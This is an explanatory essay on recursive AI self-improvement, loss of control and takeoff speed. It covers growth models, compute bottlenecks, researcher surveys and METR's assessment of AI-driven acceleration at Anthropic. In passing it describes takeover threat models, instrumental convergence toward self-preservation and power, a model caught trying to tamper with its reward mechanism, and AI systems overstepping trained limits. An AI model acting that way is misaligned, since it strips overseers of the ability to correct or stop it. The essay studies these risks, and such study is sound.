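# Runaway AI self-improvement, loss of control and the case for a slow path to general intelligence

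## What would it mean to lose control of an AI that improves itself?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The idea is nearly as old as AI research. Some researchers expect that such a process would quickly produce machines that surpass their developers and take control from them. Others find this unlikely because they think seizing control requires kinds of goal-setting and planning that engineers find hard to build, and that general intelligence, meaning competence across more or less any task, grows slowly through culture and teaching. The dispute matters in practice because AI companies now use their current systems to do much of the work of building the next ones.

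### Control and its loss

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out that much of the writing on the subject never settles on a definition of control. They define being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably attain them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, because no amount of effort makes a win reliable.

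People control a machine when they can set goals for it and see those goals met. Chin and colleagues name four requirements for this. The people in charge must be able to choose goals and change them later. They need a working loop of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do and stepping in. They need a wide enough range of responses to cope with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. The goals of the parts must also align with the goals of the whole. For example, managers at a company that uses an AI agent for customer service lose some control if they cannot change the agent's instructions, if they never see its conversations, if it makes more mistakes in an hour than the staff can correct in a week, or if its training rewarded closing conversations when the company wants satisfied customers.

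Control of an AI system comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. Air Canada lost control in a small way when its chatbot granted a discount against company policy. The debate about advanced AI concerns a larger loss, in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems that matter to them and cannot easily regain that ability. The international scientific report that governments commissioned at their 2023 summit on AI safety uses a similar definition. In the summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control is difficult or impossible.

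Takeover is loss of control that AI systems bring about by acting against people's wishes, but people could lose control in other ways. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, suggested one in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* in October 2026. He thought people might well have the means to reverse course and might still refuse to use them, because cheap superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring benefits that are hard to give up. Strictly speaking, people who have a working off switch and will not press it are still in control, but after some years of depending on the system, their situation might be hard to distinguish from having lost control.

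### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The classic argument comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good held that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

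The first step of Good's argument is close to a proof, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But an intelligence explosion doesn't follow, since each better machine might be harder to design than the last. A machine that needed a century to produce a slightly better one would still fit Good's definition. An explosion requires each round of progress to come faster than the one before. Whether it would is an empirical question, which economists and AI researchers try to settle with growth models.

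Under Good's proviso, the machine itself must explain how to control it. Its advice is useful only if the machine is already honest and cooperative, so its makers must have solved much of the control problem before they can ask for help with the rest.

Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby. A little more money would buy a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then advance far faster than ever before. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, which was badly wrong, but the reasoning did not depend on the date. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought there was probably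 none. A selfish machine might not care to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Good answered the objection that machines feel nothing, and so cannot have motives, by pointing out that a homing missile already behaves as if it had one.

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, defines a self-improving AI as one that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. Its staff still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust. There is a wide range of situations short of full autonomy in which AI does most of the work of AI research and people direct it.

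The full form is harder to control than a fixed machine because people must learn again about each successor what they had learned about the system before it, and they may play a smaller part in building each one. Zittrain likens the process to a family tree in which every AI produces a better child, and notes that people might also ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". They would then have given up setting the goals, the first of the four requirements, even if every AI did exactly what its parent asked. Anthropic worries that misalignment could compound. Present models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their makers or users intended. As models build their successors, such lapses could become more frequent and less well understood until people lost control.

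### How companies build today's systems

Good's phrase about a machine improving itself suggests a system that modifies itself as it runs. With present technology, self-improvement would look more like AI systems doing the work of developing the next model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build an AI model in stages. They first collect and clean an enormous body of data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run a neural network through billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and the network gradually learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, most of it from things people wrote.

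Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it on more examples from a particular field, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted outputs and penalises unwanted ones. The reward can come from human judgements of which answer is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code works. Much recent progress has come from training models this way to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer.

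A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. To make one, developers surround a model with an agent harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model proposes a step, such as a web search or a computer command. The harness carries out the step and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next one. This repeats until the task is finished or something goes wrong.

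AI can contribute at every one of these stages by writing the training code, generating artificial data, grading answers or reworking the harness. But AI can improve AI without the process running away. In a technique called distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student becomes much more capable at little cost. Since the method needs a stronger model to start from, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note, it cannot by itself push the best models further, which is what the runaway argument requires AI to do.

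### The runaway argument

The argument that self-improving AI would take control rests on four premises.

1. AI systems can do the work of improving AI systems.
2. Each improvement speeds up the next, so that AI passes in a short time from roughly human level to far beyond it.
3. The systems that come out of this process pursue goals of their own, which conflict with what people want.
4. People cannot stop or correct such systems.

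If all four hold, AI systems take control from people and keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) briefly makes much the same argument: if AIs can outsmart people, many of them pursue goals, and some of those goals conflict with human interests, then the AIs have a reason to prefer a world that they run.

The second premise concerns takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the fast view, in which automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company's laboratories before outsiders see any effect on the economy. The premise may be stronger than the conclusion needs. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which restates the argument for existential risk in order to test it, describes two routes to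 rapid disaster. One is an intelligence explosion, and the other is AI that is very good at strategy and at designing technology, however long it took to become so.

An AI might acquire goals that nobody gave it because developers reward behaviour and hope that the model learns the right aim, rather than writing its aims in directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. In goal misspecification, the stated goal allows readings that its writers did not intend, as a badly drafted law leaves loopholes. In goal misgeneralisation, the model behaves as intended throughout training and testing but diverges in use, because it had learned a different goal that happened to produce the same behaviour. The paper also argues that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gather power, an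 idea known as instrumental convergence.

The fourth premise sounds the most far-fetched if one thinks of today's products, since a company can withdraw a misbehaving model much as a car maker recalls a faulty car. According to the premise, recalls will stop working at some point because the system could foresee them and prevent them. The premise therefore depends heavily on the other three. A system with no aims of its own has no reason to resist a recall, and one no cleverer than its makers would often fail if it tried.

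### The slow-path argument

The reply has three premises.

1. To take control, an AI system would have to set goals flexibly and plan far ahead, and both are hard to engineer.
2. General intelligence grows slowly, through culture and teaching.
3. Slow growth gives people time to notice errors and correct them.

It concludes that a rapid loss of control is unlikely, which is a weaker claim than saying that people will stay in control.

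The first premise relies on a distinction between intelligence and goals. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, in Scientific American, argues that intelligence provides the means to achieve a goal but not the goal itself. Animals have a drive to survive because it evolved through natural selection, and AI systems have no such history. This answers the worry that a machine will rebel out of something like pride or fear. It is a much weaker response to instrumental convergence, the idea that a system would protect itself merely because it can't finish its task once someone has switched it off.

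The best source for the second premise is the philosopher Neil Levy's *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). Levy argues that people owe their success far more to cumulative culture than to individual brainpower. Cumulative culture is the knowledge and skill that build up over generations because people copy, teach and improve them. Machines that relied on processing power alone, "without the scaffolding of culture", would therefore probably not outcompete us intellectually.

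Scaffolding here means the support from parents, teachers, language and institutions that lets a learner do what it could not do alone. AI engineers use the word for the software around a model, as do Bengio, Clare and colleagues. That software might give the model a web browser and a file for notes, but it doesn't teach the model anything. "Agent harness" is a clearer name for it.

Levy's paper supports the slow path less than it might seem to. Levy thought it reasonable to expect machines much more intelligent than people within this century, saw no obstacle in principle to their acquiring culture, and described a "cultural ratchet" by which AIs with a culture of their own might improve rapidly. The paper's reassurance rests instead on the argument that collective reasoning works better among minds that differ, so AIs would have a reason to keep people around and thriving. Levy called none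 of this decisive. The importance of culture gives reason to expect slow progress in AI only if machines cannot quickly take in what people took millennia to accumulate.

The reasoning behind the third premise is that AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, before it does so dramatically, so people should see the change coming. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this view, on which the passage beyond human level would take years, long enough to develop safety measures and adapt the rules. The premise does not address whether people would use that time well.

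The two sides disagree about speed, about goals, and about whether people could correct a system in time, though a believer in the slow path can accept that AI can help to improve AI. Speed seems to matter most to the people who disagree. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, had said about AI risk. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises at which each pair first diverged. Of these root disagreements, 40 per cent were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts and only 11 per cent about values. One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable,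 but a central disagreement was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. If they settled that, four of their other disagreements would disappear. The guests of one podcast are hardly a fair sample of expert opinion, and the human reviewers checked how well the models had extracted the arguments, which is easier than judging where two arguments diverge.

### Fast improvement, independent goals and loss of control

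The runaway argument strings together three things that can each occur without the others.

AI could improve very fast without having goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building a Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but does not act in the world. It could help human scientists work much faster while leaving decisions to them. Keeping prediction separate from action may take effort. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), even a pure predictor has an implicit incentive to make the future easier to predict, for instance by nudging its users toward questions with more predictable answers.

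A system can also pursue an aim its makers never intended without improving itself and without anyone losing control. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues report that one leading developer has caught a model trying to tamper with the mechanism that rewarded it, though the attempts failed. Zittrain refers to a more recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI systems overstepped limits their training was supposed to instil, particularly when they faced problems with no solution. Zittrain sets a high bar for what counts as a catastrophe but sees plenty to worry about short of one.

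People could also lose control to systems that improve slowly and have no hostile intentions. Some researchers describe a "gradual disempowerment" in which AI takes over work, economic decisions and the running of the state, and floods the culture with its output, until institutions no longer serve human interests and nobody can reverse the change. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this with sudden takeover and rates the existing forecasts of it as rather unlikely. But the mechanism does not require a clever AI. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people made with AI, where judges lose some control over fact-finding although no machine gains any. Levy suggests in a footnote that an AI with only a little intelligence, if it were sentient and had access to the right equipment, might endanger people more than a superintelligence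 would, and compares this to having our fate in the hands of a toddler.

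## Can AI improvement feed on itself until it runs away?

Better AI can do more research, but the remaining research gets harder. Whether AI progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect grows faster, and economists have a simple model for working that out.

### One program or a whole research organisation

Early writers pictured a single program rewriting its own code. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. As *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises the idea, an intelligence explosion happens when a system uses its thinking power to improve its thinking and the returns accelerate.

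The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed this as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power, the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, how strongly it resists improvement. At first, people supply the effort. Once the system does most of the work on itself, every gain in intelligence adds to the effort, and growth speeds up unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast.

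The idea of a single program that rewrites itself describes today's systems poorly, because they improve through new data and training. The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a better description in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the fact that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can automate. Tools that automate research help to build better tools, so the technology improves recursively even though no single system improves itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that together can do any task, including developing new services. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly models the whole process of AI development rather than an isolated agent. That process includes evaluating, training and deploying successors, and people can remain part of it.

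The systems in this second kind of loop don't need goals of their own. Each can do a single job and then stop. The feedback comes from the company using this year's products to build next year's. Drexler thought people could guide and monitor such a process from outside the central research loop without slowing it down, but he also warned that the same services would make it easier to build dangerous agents.

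Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the automated workforce could equal about 20 million human researchers, though they allow that the figure could be ten times too high or too low. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate each day by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model uses on a research task that takes a person one working day. The estimate assumes AI that matches expert researchers at today's running costs. It also assumes that every chip OpenAI uses for running models goes to research, which would leave none for customers.

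### The growth model

Charles Jones, an economist, devised the standard model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it follows the level of software, A, which measures how much AI systems can do with a fixed amount of computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers of a given ability. Research effort is R, c is a constant, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises:

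dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers add to progress. If it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, c · R^λ · A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, that rate falls toward zero as software improves.

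If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software lets those chips run proportionally more AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Economists usually compare λ and β using the returns to research, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come faster. It continues at a steady exponential pace if r is exactly 1 and slows if r is below 1.

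Each time software doubles, the automated workforce doubles too, but keeping the pace of progress steady takes 2^(1/r) times as much research effort. If r is 1.2, effort must grow 1.8 times, so a doubled workforce is more than enough and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, effort must grow 2.7 times, so a doubled workforce is too small and progress slows.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the one before, so the times run 6 months, 5.2, 4.5 and so on. These times have a finite sum, so in the formula infinitely many doublings take place within about 46 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 23 per cent longer than the last.

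| r | Software after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.5 times the starting level | 9 times | 18 times |
| 1 | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times |
| 1.2 | 4.5 times | 38 times | 1,800 times |

For a year or so, someone measuring progress would struggle to tell these cases apart. Even on the explosive path, the pace takes about 42 months to reach ten times its starting value, so an accelerating process can look ordinary for most of its course. A process that is slowing down can still make software 18 times better in three years.

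Progress could also jump suddenly without then accelerating. The example assumes that AI researchers begin at the pace people had set, but handing over the work might speed it up at once. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a middle estimate of about eight times for this initial speed-up. If the first doubling then took three weeks instead of six months, even r = 0.7 would fit what used to be three years of progress into about eight months, though progress would slow throughout. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of r is 1.2. They think it somewhat more likely than not that automation would compress three years of AI progress into one, and give about a 20 per cent chance to more than ten years in one.

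No real quantity becomes infinite after 46 months, and researchers who use the formula expect something to break down first. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, identifies one candidate, the formula's assumption that improvement is continuous, with every gain feeding back at once. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If it stays fixed, only a limited number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, because each cycle may bring a bigger gain than the last, but it cannot become infinite at a particular date.

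Ord illustrates the exception with a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist. In the model, AI systems working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This works only because the generation time shrinks towards zero.

Training a leading model can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues note. In the example with r at 1.2, the doubling time falls to three months after about two years. From then on, either each training run must deliver more than one doubling or developers must find a shorter loop. They can sometimes keep improving a model they have already trained. AI could also speed up training, a possibility Ord takes from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025).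 Ord still expects the generation time to reach a minimum. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin, 2026), Ord said self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared it with the growth in software efficiency. The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The uncertainty is large. For language models, the range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value was about 1.1 to 3.2, but the ranges for the other two fields started at 0.7 and 0.4, well below the threshold.

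Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, the pace of progress grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Progress that takes a year at today's speed would then take five weeks. They make clear that this calculation leaves out all the bottlenecks.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, which replaced papers with the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power after the release of ChatGPT. Software efficiency had grown at about the same rate as these combined inputs, and dividing its growth rate by theirs gives an r just under 1. The study's two methods, both reasonable, therefore put r on opposite sides of 1, the threshold between an explosion and a slowdown.

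Paper counts miss ideas that come from neighbouring fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a type of connection that came out of work on computer vision. Company figures leave out academic research. Companies also bought far more chips during the years the estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only at large scale, so part of what looks like better software may be the effect of more chips. That would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates also ignore progress in post-training and in the tools around a model, which would make them too low. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concluded that explosive growth in software was plausible and that developers should prepare for it, though the evidence did not settle the matter. That still seems right, because the estimates neither show that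 r is above 1 nor justify confidence that it is below 1.

In most of these models, A tracks efficiency, so an explosion would mean more AI workers, but not necessarily smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would arguably make little difference to the world. If greater ability matters more than greater numbers, the real returns could be higher than the estimates. Ord regards the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could always choose to work on intelligence instead.

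### Computing power as a brake

Researchers need chips to test new ideas. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. When it is close to zero, they add nothing, like extra drivers without lorries. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes, so AI progress could in principle accelerate through software alone. In their second model, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, σ was about zero. The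 same data give both results, and which one is right depends on whether small experiments show what will work at full scale. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from small ones, but nobody knows how far such methods can go.

Milder bottlenecks limit the process without stopping it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which labour and computing power are slightly hard to substitute for each other, with σ at about 0.83. If the supply of chips is fixed, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by at most about 30 times. Progress would not explode in the mathematical sense, but at that limit a year of progress would take 12 days. Ho and Whitfill make a simpler adjustment. They estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which implies that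 doubling labour alone achieves about a third of what doubling both inputs would. Multiplying their estimates of r by a third puts all of them below 1.

Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks that all contribute to the result and cannot easily replace one another. In the strictest version, if people must still do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. Only AI that can take over part of that tenth would raise the limit. The model therefore distinguishes efficiency, which makes AI cheaper at tasks it can already do, from capability, which reduces the number of tasks that only people can do. An intelligence explosion driven by efficiency gains alone would stall once the human tasks limited the pace of research.

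In Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains that strong demand from paying customers leaves less computing capacity for research in the short term. In the longer term, the same demand brings in money for more chips, creating a second, slower feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loops add up, so better AI could sustain its own acceleration through revenue and investment even where the software loop is too weak to do so alone. Chip supply is already growing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total thinking work that AI can do is growing hundreds of times faster. Once AI accounts for a large share of research, total research effort would surge even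 if r were below 1. But expanding the chip supply takes factories, power stations and years of construction, so this kind of growth gives more warning than a loop that runs entirely inside a data centre.

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available estimates to check whether the loop already sustains itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises performance on many tests, and calculated that a self-sustaining loop would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent a point. By this rough measure the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although the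 gain per point appears to be rising.

### The sceptics' case from diminishing returns

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that if models were automating their own improvement, each step should take less human work and computing power than the one before. Instead, the leading companies have had to increase their spending at least as fast as their models have improved, which the paper takes as a refutation of Good's argument.

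The evidence about costs is sound, but the conclusion does not follow. In the growth model, each step gets harder whenever β is above zero, including on the path that ends in an explosion. With r at 1.2, every doubling of software requires 1.8 times the effort to keep up the pace, but progress accelerates because the workforce doubles. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same distinction between the work an improvement takes and the time it takes. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on shared results, so progress could speed up even as individual discoveries took more work. The rising costs do show that companies needed more money, chips and people to make progress in those years, and that no self-sustaining loop was producing it.

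Field and colleagues summarise a broader objection from the AI researcher François Chollet, that fundamental constraints or diminishing returns would stop AI from racing beyond human understanding and control. The best support for this objection comes from science as a whole, which already improves itself by turning discoveries into instruments and methods for later research, yet has not exploded. As fields grow, researchers duplicate more work and spend more time on coordination. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed more and more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

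Defenders of the runaway argument accept these findings but reply that the loop has been incomplete in science. A better microscope does not produce more biologists, whereas better AI software immediately lets a company run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Ord cites a historical case in which the workforce did grow with ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the last million years, the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, as more people produced more ideas and better technology supported more people. That loop accelerated for a very long time, but on a timescale of millennia.

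This reply is strong on labour but much weaker on the shortage of chips. Chollet's objection also has some force as a warning about extrapolation. The models are based on economies whose inputs grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested them on a research workforce that grows a thousandfold. Some problems have to be solved in order, so extra researchers can't start on the second until the first is solved.

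Progress must also end eventually, because every chip has a physical limit and every algorithm has a best possible version. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software efficiency can still improve by 6 to 16 powers of ten. The lower figure allows about 20 doublings, which in the worked example is just enough for the pace to increase tenfold. Individual parts of the system could hit their limits much sooner. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double its efficiency. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at and the other parts then hold back progress. They also think that acceleration is most likely in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and that it may not spread quickly to messier work.

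### What AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey on the subject, covering 2,778 researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. Some of them answered a question about a version of the runaway argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to figures published by AI Impacts, 29 per cent of the 299 who answered thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer, about an even chance, has changed little since 2016.

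Forecasters asked about a specific date were more doubtful. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, ran a small pilot study with 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median specialist gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and software, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave it an 8 per cent chance.

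In the most recent study, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025, asking for their reasons as well as their odds. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But 16 interviews included some technical scepticism about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and most of them expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk.

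Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers pointed out that confident objections had proved wrong year after year. Academics answered that companies have every reason to exaggerate to please investors, and some admitted that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage a university career. Field and colleagues interviewed only 25 of the 182 people they invited, and the sample was not random, so the proportions are a poor guide to the profession as a whole. The interviews took place before AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies.

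## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

The growth model describes a company in which AI does all the research. No company has reached that point, but some now use their own models so heavily that researchers can try to measure the effect. METR made the most thorough attempt, studying Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff surveys, counts of code, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi.

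METR first checked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of many test scores that Cunningham and colleagues also used. Since October 2025 the scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

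METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported when it released Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) was a single jump on an otherwise unchanged trend.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR is confident that computing power does not explain it, since Anthropic's training computing power was not growing faster than before. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in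 late 2025.

The estimate could be too high. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's caveat that progress on "messy" tasks may be slower. Anthropic's models may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. METR finds a smaller speed-up when it compares models from all developers.

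Progress across the industry has also sped up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found that the best score from any developer began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies began to build reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and again linked it to reasoning models. AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code in 2024, so a new training method can evidently nearly double the pace of progress without any feedback loop. If Anthropic was late to benefit from that method, some of its recent acceleration was catching up.

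METR's estimate could also be too low, because AI may take over more research tasks and speed up research further. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, whereas a shortage of chips is the main constraint in the growth models. But METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion.

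Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give away trade secrets and help other developers go faster too. That reasoning is plausible, but it also serves Anthropic's interests as the company prepares to sell shares to the public.

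There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. It takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed some minds. METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In a public document in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR compared the document with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

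### Why lines of code overstate the gain

Some of Anthropic's own figures are much larger than METR's. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

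Kwa (2026), a METR researcher offering a personal view, estimated how much producing eight times as much code would raise a researcher's total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, total output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increases and β is the share of time that used to go on coding. With M at 8 and β at 0.5, total output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

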